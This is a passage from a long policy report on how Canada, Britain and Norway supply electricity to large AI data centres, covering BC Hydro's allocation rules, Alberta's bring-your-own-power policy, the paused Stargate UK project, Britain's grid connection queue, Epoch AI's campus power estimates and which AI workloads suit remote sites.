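| Data sovereignty, including foreign control and access | 30% |
| Jobs, training and other benefits to communities and the province | 20% |
| Environmental effects, including heat recovery and efficient use of power and water | 10% |
| Benefits and impacts for First Nations | 10% |

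Data sovereignty is worth 30 of the 100 points, as much as all of BC Hydro's own gains and losses combined. The American developer would get 70 points with none for sovereignty and full marks on everything else. A Canadian applicant with full marks for sovereignty would need only 41 of the other 70 points to beat it. The American developer could raise its score by reserving part of the site for Canadian data, or by renting from a Canadian company that applied in its own name, but either way it would lose some control over the site or its use.

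A selected project gets or keeps a place in BC Hydro's grid queue, but it still faces more studies and isn't guaranteed electricity. If it isn't receiving power by the end of 2034, it loses its place and its deposit, under a clause that has no exception for delays on BC Hydro's side. Projects that aren't selected leave the queue.

Developers would gain little from suing BC Hydro, so independent courts protect them less. To take part, they must waive most of their claims against it, and if a court ignores the waiver, damages are limited to the cost of preparing the application. The rules also let BC Hydro use its discretion with "no requirement to act reasonably or provide reasons", although an independent lawyer observes the process. A Norwegian grid company could hardly publish such terms, because it must treat customers objectively.

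BC Hydro planned to notify applicants in mid-September, according to its *Emerging industries connections* page, but it does not appear to have announced any winners by early December. By then the province had a new Conservative government under Premier Lorne Doerkson, which wants to make large amounts of power available to mining and LNG. Cruickshank (2026), in *B.C.’s data centres are getting tangled up in politics and protests*, reports that data centres may be sidelined and that Doerkson has said little about them. Applicants that have met every deadline since March may still not know whether the new government wants their projects.

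In *Welcome or Not?*, Watson (2026) describes residents from Terrace to Kamloops questioning AI proposals and calling for new rules.

### Alberta and Saskatchewan: bring your own power

Private companies generate Alberta's electricity, mostly from gas, and sell it in a competitive market. The province has no large public hydropower system to share out. In June 2025 its grid operator limited new large connections to a total of 1,200 MW, about a tenth of the province's record demand, until 2028. The provincial government wants developers who need more to build their own generation, and it has changed the law to favour those who do.

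In theory, a developer that pays for its own gas power station avoids both the grid queue and a utility's selection committee. An AI company can plan a gigawatt project in Alberta, which British Columbia's rules don't allow. Alberta has plenty of gas, and households don't have to pay for the power station.

The developer still needs permission to build that power station, and may be refused. Synapse Real Estate Corp. planned a data centre complex near the town of Olds with 1.4 GW of gas-fired generation, six times the power planned for Narvik. It applied to the Alberta Utilities Commission, the independent regulator that decides whether a power plant is in the public interest. The commission rejected the application on 17 August 2026, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Alberta Utilities Commission rejects power plant for Olds, Alta., data centre plan* (2026). The grid could not have supplied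 the complex instead, because the complex was larger than the 1,200 MW that the operator had offered to all large customers combined.

Olds is only one case, and other projects may succeed, but it shows that developers who generate their own power still face rationing. They have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection, and persuade a regulator and the neighbours. The rules on sites are also getting tighter. In November 2026 Alberta proposed a 600-metre buffer between data centres and homes and limits on building on farmland, with exceptions for some projects already under way (Friesen, 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*). *Data Centre West 2026* (Vincent, 2026) reports that developers and utilities at an industry conference in Calgary that September were preoccupied with firm power and community acceptance.

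Alberta's power is also not low-carbon. At full load, 1.4 GW uses 12.3 TWh a year, and generating that in efficient gas plants releases four to five million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Alberta therefore offers no carbon benefit to a developer that went abroad for clean hydropower and could burn gas just as easily in Texas.

Neighbouring Saskatchewan has adopted the same policy. New data centres there must supply their own power, and the province was considering more than 30 applications in August 2026, according to Friesen (2026) in *Saskatchewan tells new data centres to bring their own power*.

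### Federal money and company plans

Canada's federal government funds computing but doesn't control the country's hydroelectric dams. In December 2024 it launched a C$2 billion sovereign compute strategy, with up to C$700 million for private data centre projects, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help Canadian companies and researchers pay for computing time. In January 2026 it invited proposals for sovereign data centres of more than 100 MW, which could lead to memoranda of understanding. A memorandum can help a developer raise money, but it gives no right to electricity, which the developer must still seek through Hydro-Québec, BC Hydro or a provincial regulator.

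The strategy's entire C$2 billion would buy only about 30 to 35 MW of frontier compute at the IEA's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt.

Ottawa has also written principles under which developers should talk to communities early and openly. MacPherson (2026) points out in *No Public Input on Ottawa’s Public Input Principles for Data Centre Development* that the government drafted them without consulting the public directly.

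Company announcements in Canada need the same care as those in Norway. The Canadian Press' *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026) cites a government document for the 20 GW figure, about 67 times what British Columbia has allocated to AI. Most of that capacity has no obvious source of public power.

Bell, one of Canada's largest telephone companies, announced in May 2025 that it would build up to 500 MW of hydropowered AI data centres in British Columbia. Its first site, a 7 MW facility at Kamloops, had the American chip company Groq as a partner. That site is too small for BC Hydro's competition, which starts at 10 MW. The larger sites that make up most of the 500 MW will have to compete unless they already had the necessary signed agreements with BC Hydro.

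Telus, Bell's main rival in western Canada, opened an AI data centre at Rimouski in Quebec in September 2025 and planned another at Kamloops. It owns the sites and rents computing power mainly to Canadian customers, which is close to what the provinces mean by sovereignty. These sites would not meet OpenAI's or Anthropic's needs for training a large model.

Microsoft has made the firmest commitment to Canada of the large American companies, promising in December 2025 to spend C$7.5 billion there over two years. New capacity is due from the second half of 2026. This is a spending plan rather than a contract with a host, but Microsoft can pay for it without first finding a customer. OpenAI has expressed interest in Canadian data centres since 2025 but does not appear to have contracted for one.

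### Should public hydropower go to foreign AI companies?

The best argument for selling power to data centres is the revenue. Under Hydro-Québec's proposed rate, a terawatt-hour sold to a data centre would bring in C$130 million, against about C$65 million from an ordinary large customer. Over a year, 300 MW of data centres at full load would pay C$171 million more than a smelter using the same power. Because the public owns the utility, the extra revenue could hold down household bills or build wind farms. AI companies can afford the higher rate because electricity is a small part of their costs, while the same increase might close a smelter.

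Data centres can also help the grid by stopping part of their work on the coldest winter evenings, which frees power when a province with electric heating needs it most. British Columbia asks them to do very little of this and could ask for more.

The case against selling starts with the old dams that supply cheap hydropower. Earlier generations paid for them, and no one can build more at the same cost. Once the surplus is gone, each new data centre forces the utility to buy electricity from new projects, and if the data centre pays less than that electricity costs, everyone else makes up the difference. New projects also take years to build, and those in British Columbia's latest round won't operate until 2032 at the earliest. Charging more today won't make them start sooner, so until supply catches up, power sold to AI data centres is unavailable to mines and LNG plants.

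Those other users may also bring more local benefit from the same power. Mines and factories employ more people per unit of electricity than a finished data centre does, and an LNG plant in British Columbia that can't get grid power will probably burn its own gas. But the emissions argument can also favour data centres, because a developer that British Columbia turns away may build a gas plant in Alberta, leaving total emissions no lower.

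Households are harder to compete with for electricity than either of these rivals, because they vote. A government would have trouble defending its decision to give hydropower to an American company if it then raised bills or asked people to save electricity in a cold winter.

Whether to supply a data centre, and at what price, should depend on what the electricity's owner could otherwise earn from it, which varies widely between these hosts. In northern Norway in 2025, selling the trapped surplus to almost anyone was better than wasting it. Iceland can't export electricity, so its main alternative to a data centre is another smelter. Quebec can sell to New York and New England, where Hydro-Québec has long-term contracts, so it should charge a data centre at least what those customers would pay after transmission costs. On that test, 13 cents is easier to defend than the old industrial rate.

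British Columbia's approach is the hardest to justify on economic grounds. Its minimum premium is ten per cent, while Hydro-Québec believes data centres will pay a premium of 100 per cent. Bidders may offer more, but price is only part of a criterion that counts for 30 per cent of the score, so the province could give scarce power to a Canadian company at a modest premium and turn down a foreign one willing to pay double. That may be reasonable if the province wants sovereign compute, but to get the most value from its dams, it should set aside fewer megawatts for sovereignty and auction the rest.

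## Britain: allied law without available power

Companies from around the world bring their disputes to Britain's courts, and the country shares intelligence with the United States as closely as any ally does, but it lacks Norway's or Canada's hydropower. Good law and a strong alliance do not seem to have been enough on their own to attract much frontier compute. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, and Microsoft had left Nscale's data centre at Loughton in Essex.

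### Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, as President Donald Trump arrived for a state visit. OpenAI would consider taking up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 over time, for uses such as public services, finance, research and national security. The chips would go to several sites, but OpenAI named only Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, northeast England.

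Nscale planned about 2.2 kW per chip at Loughton. At that rate, the first stage of 8,000 chips would need 17 MW and the full project of 31,000 would need 67 MW, less than a third of the power planned for Narvik. Cobalt Park has about 35 MW of data centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. If the space were free, that would be enough for the first stage but only about half of the full project. When OpenAI paused its plans in April 2026, the park had no live planning applications for more capacity and no construction under way.

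In July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before the announcement, according to *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026). A longer summary, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that official records list no meetings between the local authorities in North Tyneside and either OpenAI or Nscale. Nvidia met the regional authority, but only five months after the launch. Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside. Asked about visits, OpenAI repeated its April statement.

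People familiar with the project told the Guardian that the British government had hurriedly brought Nscale and OpenAI together because it needed a big announcement for Trump's visit. One of them thought the project never had a chance. These sources are anonymous and may want to shift blame onto the government. A company can also learn a lot about a site without going there. Still, a developer that seriously expected to have 8,000 chips running within about six months would normally have talked to the local planners.

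### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project. The average wholesale price rose by about a fifth between the summer of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. For 8,000 chips, the increase adds roughly $3 million a year to the electricity bill, while renting the same chips at the rate in Microsoft's first Narvik contract would cost about $190 million a year.

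Regulation is a weaker explanation. The main dispute was over whether AI developers may train models on copyrighted books and music without permission. The government had leaned towards allowing it, but backed away after musicians protested and adopted a holding position in late March. Stargate UK was meant to run finished models, which rules about training data hardly affect. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar rules. He thought energy costs and overstretched global plans were more likely reasons.

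Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before selling shares to the public. The best evidence for this is that OpenAI also failed to agree a deal in Narvik, where power is much cheaper. Trying to spend less could explain both.

The two explanations are compatible. A company that is cutting back will probably start with projects that have high running costs and no buildings. OpenAI may therefore have made cuts to limit its spending, and Britain's energy costs may have made the project there an easy choice.

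Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, suspected that OpenAI also wanted to press ministers for more support. If so, it has gained little. The government promised discounts for some AI Growth Zones a month before the pause, and OpenAI has never said publicly what electricity price would bring it back.

In early December 2026, Stargate UK was still on hold. OpenAI had neither cancelled it nor announced a restart, and had no known contract with Nscale for British capacity. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes investment pledges linked to the September 2025 visit as abandoned.

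Britain also gained less from the alliance than was promised during the visit. American companies had pledged £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure, alongside a "Tech Prosperity Deal" between the two governments. The deal, only an informal memorandum, soon stalled over farm products, online safety rules and Britain's two per cent tax on the revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Talks have partly resumed, but the United States has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Andy Burnham, who has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, had signalled before taking office that he would drop his predecessor's "tech boosterism". Kirkwood finds Burnham's approach in office more scattered, and the government is willing to discuss the tax.

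### Loughton: a customer and a permit, but no electricity

Loughton was a more serious project than Stargate UK. It had a site, outline planning approval from 2024 and a committed customer, Microsoft. Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips there in the first quarter of 2027, using 50 MW at first and up to 90 MW later (Nscale, 2025). Microsoft would use them for its cloud service, Azure. The two companies said it would be Britain's largest AI supercomputer.

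The first delay moved the opening from 2026 to early 2027 so that Nscale could get newer Nvidia processors, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears*. The town council wanted proof that the data centre would not strain the local grid or raise residents' bills. Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre* reports that the council also called for a new planning application because Nscale had changed its plans. But the decision belongs to Epping Forest District Council, and the objections don't appear to have stopped the project.

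Electricity was harder to get. Nscale had an agreement for a 90 MW connection, but *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. By October the connection date had slipped to the 2030s. A British connection agreement gives a developer a right to be connected once the necessary work on the network is finished, and that work can take years longer than planned.

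Microsoft then withdrew. It confirmed this on 19 October, according to the AFP report *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) notes that the company declined to comment to the BBC. Two days later, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) quoted a Microsoft spokesperson who said only that the decision "relates to a single site" and that the partnership with Nscale would continue.

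The cause given in Patrizio's headline is a journalist's explanation, which Microsoft has not publicly confirmed. Nscale came closest to confirming it when it described the problem as an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" with no effect on its other contracts. The explanation is still very likely right, because Microsoft needed computing capacity in 2027, and chips bought for that year would be badly out of date by the time the grid could power them. The companies are also still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. But Microsoft declined an option at Nscale's Texas data centre a month later, so it may also have wanted to depend less on Nscale.

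Reliable courts could not have saved the deal. They would probably have made Microsoft honour its contract if Nscale had delivered on time, but they would also have enforced Nscale's delivery date. Pratty notes that data centre companies sometimes have to compensate customers for delays, but neither Nscale nor Microsoft has disclosed whether Nscale owes Microsoft anything.

Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. It has reportedly talked to Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of fuel cells, which typically turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. This electricity would probably cost more than a grid supply, but Nscale could pay twice as much for power and still do better than by waiting several years, provided it finds another customer. At the Narvik rental rate, 23,040 chips would earn about $545 million a year, while 50 MW of electricity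 at the British wholesale price costs about $48 million.

More than 100 British projects are considering gas generation while they wait for grid connections, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. This would let them bypass the queue but set back the government's plans for clean power.

### How the connection queue works

The developer of a large data centre in Britain applies to connect to either the high-voltage transmission network or a regional distribution network. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public corporation, plans the whole system. Private companies own the lines, and the regulator, Ofgem, sets the rules. The developer receives an offer with a connection date and a list of the work needed, and secures a place in the queue by accepting it.

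The order of the grid connection queue used to depend on who signed first, a system the law firm Hogan Lovells describes as "first to contract". A developer with a customer and a building permit could end up behind one with neither. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Ofgem found that developers could get an offer and hold a place cheaply, with no obligation to build. Land is also worth more with planning permission and a grid offer, so even a developer who never meant to run a data centre had a reason to apply.

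Contracted demand for connections to Britain's grid rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Actual demand across the country peaked at 45 GW in 2025/26. Data centres account for much of the queue, with 315 projects requesting about 73 GW from the transmission network, according to Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026). These projects average 232 MW each, almost exactly the size of the Narvik campus, while the average British data centre in 2025 used a 12 MW connection.

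Most of these projects will never be built. NESO told a parliamentary committee that it expected data centres to have only 5.2 GW of connected capacity in 2030 and to use just over 20 TWh that year, about 44 per cent of what they would use if they ran at full capacity all year. One reason is that data centres take about seven years on average to reach full demand after they connect. The government's target is 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030, which is more than NESO expects from all data centres.

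Some projects face waits of up to 15 years for a grid connection, according to the UK government's *Government to tackle speculative demand grid connection requests*. An AI developer would replace its chips several times in that period.

### What the reforms changed

NESO first reformed the queue for power plants, cutting it by more than half and favouring projects that were ready to build and needed for the government's clean power goal. Ofgem reports that this reform has already brought forward 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years, and it hopes for similar results with large customers.

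The work has been slower for data centres. *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), by the law firm CMS, explains that in November 2025 Ofgem published an update on demand connections and NESO asked customers in the queue for information. In March 2026 the government proposed stricter conditions for joining and staying in the queue, and a list of strategically important projects that would go to the front as capacity became available. *The new race for power*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that ministers could reserve capacity on future lines for these projects.

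In July 2026 Ofgem proposed charging data centres between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. They would get the money back once connected and lose it if they left the queue early. They would also have to show regular progress with financing, contracts and equipment. The fee would apply to data centres with connections of 40 MW or more, according to Slaughter and May. The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem had apparently not announced a final decision by early December.

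A 90 MW project like Loughton would have to deposit between £21 million and £64 million. Even the lower rate is about 18 times the deposit per megawatt in British Columbia's competition. If every data centre in the transmission queue stayed, the deposits would total between £17 billion and £52 billion, so many would surely leave.

The fee is a smaller share of project cost for AI companies than for the average developer. Ofgem equates it to 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of the average project's cost, which implies that such a project costs £9.5 million per megawatt. The IEA's estimate for an AI data centre, including chips, is three to four times as high. A developer that buys its own chips would therefore put up only about one or two per cent of its investment.

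The proposed rules would also be unfair to honest developers. Nscale was not speculating at Loughton, but under these rules network delays could tie up its money or bank credit into the 2030s. A developer in that position would have to choose between waiting and losing the fee.

A shorter queue would not necessarily help a particular site. Nscale may get power sooner if a speculative project near Loughton gives up its place, but a withdrawal in Scotland would not ease a shortage in London. Ofgem can remove speculative projects within months, whereas new lines and substations take years.

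### What AI Growth Zones offer

AI Growth Zones are areas the government has chosen for large data centres. Starmer's government promised them in five regions. Developers in the zones are supposed to get quicker planning decisions, priority access to available grid capacity and, in some locations, cheaper electricity. They might also be allowed to build their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network company. Giving the zones priority would put projects elsewhere, including Loughton, at some disadvantage.

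The discounts depend on location because Britain has a single wholesale price. When wind power fills the lines from Scotland to England, the Scottish price doesn't fall as it would in northern Norway. Instead, the system operator pays Scottish wind farms to switch off and gas plants further south to produce more. A data centre north of the bottleneck can use wind power that the lines can't carry south, and a discount gives the developer part of the benefit.

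In November 2025 the government put the planned discounts at up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and £14 in northeast England, starting in 2027. A £14 discount would have closed about a quarter of the wholesale price gap with northern Norway. At Cobalt Park, it would have saved Stargate UK about £2 million a year on its first 8,000 chips, or £8 million on all 31,000. The £8 million is about 1.5 per cent of the yearly cost of renting all the chips, so it was never likely to change OpenAI's mind.

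The British government has offered manufacturers more help than data centres. Its 2025 industrial strategy promised to cut electricity costs for thousands of energy-intensive manufacturers by up to £40 per megawatt-hour from 2027, mainly by exempting them from charges that pay for renewable energy and backup power. Data centres aren't manufacturers, so they have to rely on the Growth Zones for help.

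Scotland offers the largest discount and, in places, spare network capacity. But NESO thinks at most 20 per cent of future data centre demand could go there, because some customers need to be close to London and sites need water and fibre. Politics may lower that share, since Scotland's governing party wanted a moratorium on new data centres by the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web.

Stargate UK, the North East zone's best-known project, would have brought 67 MW if all of it had gone to Cobalt Park, but none of that has been built. That figure excludes Blyth, the zone's other main site, where the American investor Blackstone plans a separate campus. The government advertised up to £30 billion of potential investment in the zone, but the Guardian found that £20 billion of this was purely notional, according to 凤凰网.

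Campaigners also object to how the government designed the policy. Spotlight on Corruption, a British nonprofit, sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies. It found that ministers and senior officials had met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). The government replied that it welcomes environmental groups' views and that data centres should "deliver benefits for the communities that host them". The count covers only the most senior people, so more junior officials may have consulted more widely. But local opposition can delay a project just as a missing substation can, and meeting two community groups was poor preparation for it.

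### The sites that have power

British AI data centres get electricity when they are small or use an existing connection. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has been running since 2025 on about 5 MW. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used it to study with Anthropic how bad training data can corrupt a model.

Nscale is trying the same approach. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that Nscale plans to build data centres with BT, the former state telephone company, at three BT sites. They would have 14 MW in total, according to Stan. Old telephone buildings already have grid connections, so the projects can avoid much of the wait for power that defeated Loughton. The data centres would suit hospitals, banks and government departments that want their data to stay in Britain, but would be far too small to train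 a large model.

The AI cloud company Nebius has committed about £1.7 billion to expand its British AI capacity to 65 MW by 2027. That is almost as much power as all 31,000 Stargate UK chips would have needed.

A developer that wants more than that has to accept worse terms. NESO says data centre companies may be willing to take a "non-firm" connection, the British version of Norway's conditional connections. Its restrictions last until the network owner has built more lines, which could take many years in the London area. Companies were less interested in helping the grid by shifting work to quieter hours. NESO reports that not all of them see this as a priority, although Google tried it in Europe during the winter of 2022–23, when gas and power prices were very high.

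## How much frontier compute these sites supply

The British sites that have electricity are much smaller than those that leading developers use. Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest AI data centre by power that Epoch AI lists, already has 1,037 MW for its computers alone.

### The largest campuses

The table gives IT power, the electricity that reaches the computers, where Epoch AI has estimated it. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent. Figures marked with an asterisk come from companies or grid applications and may include cooling. For American sites already running, the table counts only the power already in use.

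| Campus | Running, MW | Under construction, MW | Only planned, MW | Customer or user | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | | |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | – | – | Anthropic | Running |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | – | – | SpaceX's AI business | Running |
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | – | – | OpenAI | Running |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 | – | – | Microsoft | Running |
| Monarch, West Virginia | 0 | – | 1,350* | Anthropic, for 460 MW | From late 2027 |
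| **Gulf** | | | | | |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 | 200 | 800 | OpenAI | December 2026 to January 2028 |
| **Allied hosts** | | | | | |
| Øvrebø, Norway | 42 | – | – | Possibly OpenAI | Running |
| Narvik, Norway | 0 | 92 | About 100 | Microsoft | From 2027 |
| Skien, Norway | – | 240* | – | Google | 2026 or later |
| Polarnode, Finland | – | – | 310* | Nebius, as operator | Not known |
| Strängnäs, Sweden | – | – | 750* | None named | Not known |
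| Hemnes, Norway | 0 | 0 | 1,000* | None | In the grid queue |
| Loughton, England | 0 | – | 90* | None since October 2026 | 2030s |

Datacenter Forum is the source for the Finnish campus. The table leaves out Canada because Alberta's regulator rejected the Olds power plant and British Columbia has not announced who will receive its 300 MW.

The only operating allied site in the table belongs to CoreWeave, an American neocloud. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 51,000 H100 chips, and treats OpenAI's use of it as speculative. If OpenAI does use it, the company has already been using Norwegian electricity at a site not named Stargate.

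Smaller sites would add a little to the allied total, but some of that capacity goes to customers other than American developers. Nscale is building Glomfjord for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026).

The Gulf doesn't have a gigawatt running either. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that the first 200 MW was on schedule for 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts it in December, but its latest satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly finished. Epoch AI estimated the date by comparing them with a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year behind schedule. The first 200 MW would match the whole Narvik campus and is a fifth of what OpenAI's partners plan for the UAE site.

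DayOne's 473 MW campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia, which is in neither group of countries, is the largest site outside the United States in Epoch AI's list.

### How to estimate a data centre's power from above

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, analysts then recognise an AI data centre by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation.

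Cooling equipment is the best clue to a site's power, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses it to estimate how much heat a unit can remove based on features such as the number and width of its fans. The analysts multiply that estimate by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting to get the IT power. They multiply the IT power by a peak PUE to get the power for the whole site. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

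Epoch AI calculated 210.5 MW of cooling at a Google data centre in Omaha by counting seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The water flow listed in a permit corresponds to about 212 MW. But the method can go badly wrong. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Permits are a useful check in the United States, where backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit that lists their number and size. Other countries may publish less. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 per cent of the time, which gives a range of 66 to 129 MW for Narvik's first two buildings. If Nscale switches to seawater cooling, there will be fewer fans to count, and later estimates for Narvik will have to rely more on documents.

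Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The ranking of the largest sites also varies. Another version of Epoch AI's list, with 99 sites instead of 96, puts Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle, at 1,246 MW. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth in the race to a gigawatt, while Epoch AI ranked it first.

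The four American campuses now running have a combined 3,443 MW, about 80 times as much as Øvrebø. None of these errors could account for a difference that large.

### Newer chips make Narvik look bigger

Comparing sites by megawatts understates the computing capacity of new ones. New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 818,000 H100s on 1,037 MW. Epoch AI expects Narvik's first two buildings, half of the campus, to have the equivalent of 265,000 on 92 MW. Those two buildings could therefore have about a third of New Carlisle's computing capacity with about a tenth of the power, mostly because New Carlisle's chips are older and do less work per watt.

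If each of Microsoft's Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, the full Narvik campus would have the equivalent of roughly 400,000 H100s. That would make it a substantial cluster by the standards of late 2026, though Colossus 2, the largest site by this measure, has the equivalent of 1.1 million.

Narvik won't open in late 2026, and American sites are getting the same new chips as Narvik. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued until the end of 2027, the largest site would have about four million H100 equivalents, and all of Narvik would have a tenth of that.

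### What work suits a distant site

A cluster of 100 to 250 MW in northern Norway can do most kinds of AI work, though on its own it would train the largest models more slowly than a gigawatt campus. Which work it can share with other sites depends on how much data the sites must exchange and how much delay is acceptable.

The table gives rough figures for a model with a trillion weights. A copy used to run the model takes about one terabyte, at one byte per weight. The updates exchanged in training take two terabytes, at two bytes per weight.

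| Work | What travels between sites | Connection needed | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Requests and replies | 4 gigabits a second for a million simultaneous text replies | Tens of milliseconds or more |
| Research experiments | Data beforehand, results afterwards | 100 gigabits a second moves a petabyte in 22 hours | Hours |
| Reinforcement learning | New weights one way, the model's attempts the other | 13 gigabits a second for new weights every ten minutes | Minutes |
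| Part of a training run, updates shared at every step | Updates in both directions | 800 gigabits a second if a step takes 20 seconds | Seconds |
| Part of a training run, updates shared every 100 steps | The same updates, less often | 8 gigabits a second | Minutes |

Running a finished model is the easiest work to move, because a 100 MW site is as useful per megawatt for this as a 1,000 MW site. Images and video need much more bandwidth than text, but the computation still takes longer than sending the data.

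Research experiments are nearly as easy to run at these sites. Before a developer commits to a big training run, its researchers test ideas on smaller models. Many of these experiments need only a few thousand chips, so they fit within one site, and no user is waiting for a response. But the researchers may already be using another cluster where their data is stored, and copying petabytes to Norway for a short experiment isn't worth the trouble.

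After inference, reinforcement learning may suit these sites best. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference and can use a large share of the computing. A remote site could produce them while a central cluster adjusts the weights, although the remote copies of the model would always use slightly old weights. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that it had trained this way on computers around the world. INTELLECT-2 is far smaller than a frontier model, but developers with their own fibre would have far better connections than Prime Intellect had.

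Splitting the main training run across sites is harder. In the usual method, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites average their updates after each step, so none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. A fault at Narvik could therefore delay a much larger cluster in the United States.

Developers have nevertheless trained models across several data centres at once. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had done so with GPT-4.5, and Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronised training on chips in several data centres. Neither company said how far apart the data centres were. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had linked its Fairwater site in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, about 1,100 kilometres away, with dedicated fibre so that they could work on the same training job.

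If sites shared training updates less often, ordinary connections between them would be enough. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that a method called Streaming DiLoCo could cut the bandwidth needed about 100-fold with little loss of quality. They only tested models with billions of weights, so the result doesn't prove that a frontier developer could do the same without wasting computing time.

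The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months. This suggests that distance between chips is still a disadvantage, although large sites also save money on construction and staff.

Distance alone doesn't prevent Narvik from sharing a training run with data centres in the United States. An 8,000-kilometre cable route adds about 80 milliseconds to a round trip, which is negligible compared with a 20-second training step. But the run would need hundreds of gigabits per second of reserved transatlantic capacity, and no company has announced such a link for Narvik.

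### What Microsoft plans to do in Narvik

Microsoft does not appear to have said what it will run at Narvik. *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the campus as being for Microsoft "and its customer, OpenAI". That fits OpenAI's statement in April that it would get Norwegian capacity through Microsoft, but it doesn't show how many chips OpenAI will use or what it will use them for.

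Nscale's *Infrastructure for advanced intelligence* says the company's data centres, including Narvik, are designed for both training and inference. Nscale describes its sites from Iceland to Texas the same way, so the description is weak evidence of Microsoft's plans for Narvik.

The best guess is that Microsoft will use Narvik for inference. It intended the chips at Loughton for Azure, and customers in Europe often want their data to stay there. Microsoft also has linked training sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. It could still use Narvik for research or reinforcement learning when customers are asleep, and it can change how it uses the site during a five-year contract without moving any chips.

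### Monarch: the same supplier chooses gas

In March 2026 an Nscale executive called Norway the best place in Europe, and possibly the world, for very large clusters (Kritik Bakis, *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle*). The same month, Nscale agreed to buy a site in West Virginia for its largest cluster.

The Monarch site covers up to 2,250 acres in Mason County. Nscale (2026) describes it as the first AI microgrid certified by an American state. A microgrid is a local power network that can run separately from the public grid. Nscale signed a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW of computing capacity there (Nscale, 2026).

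Microsoft left Monarch in the summer without turning its letter into a contract, and another customer took its place (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). OpenAI had done roughly the same at Narvik. Some later articles, including The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*, still listed Microsoft's letter as current.

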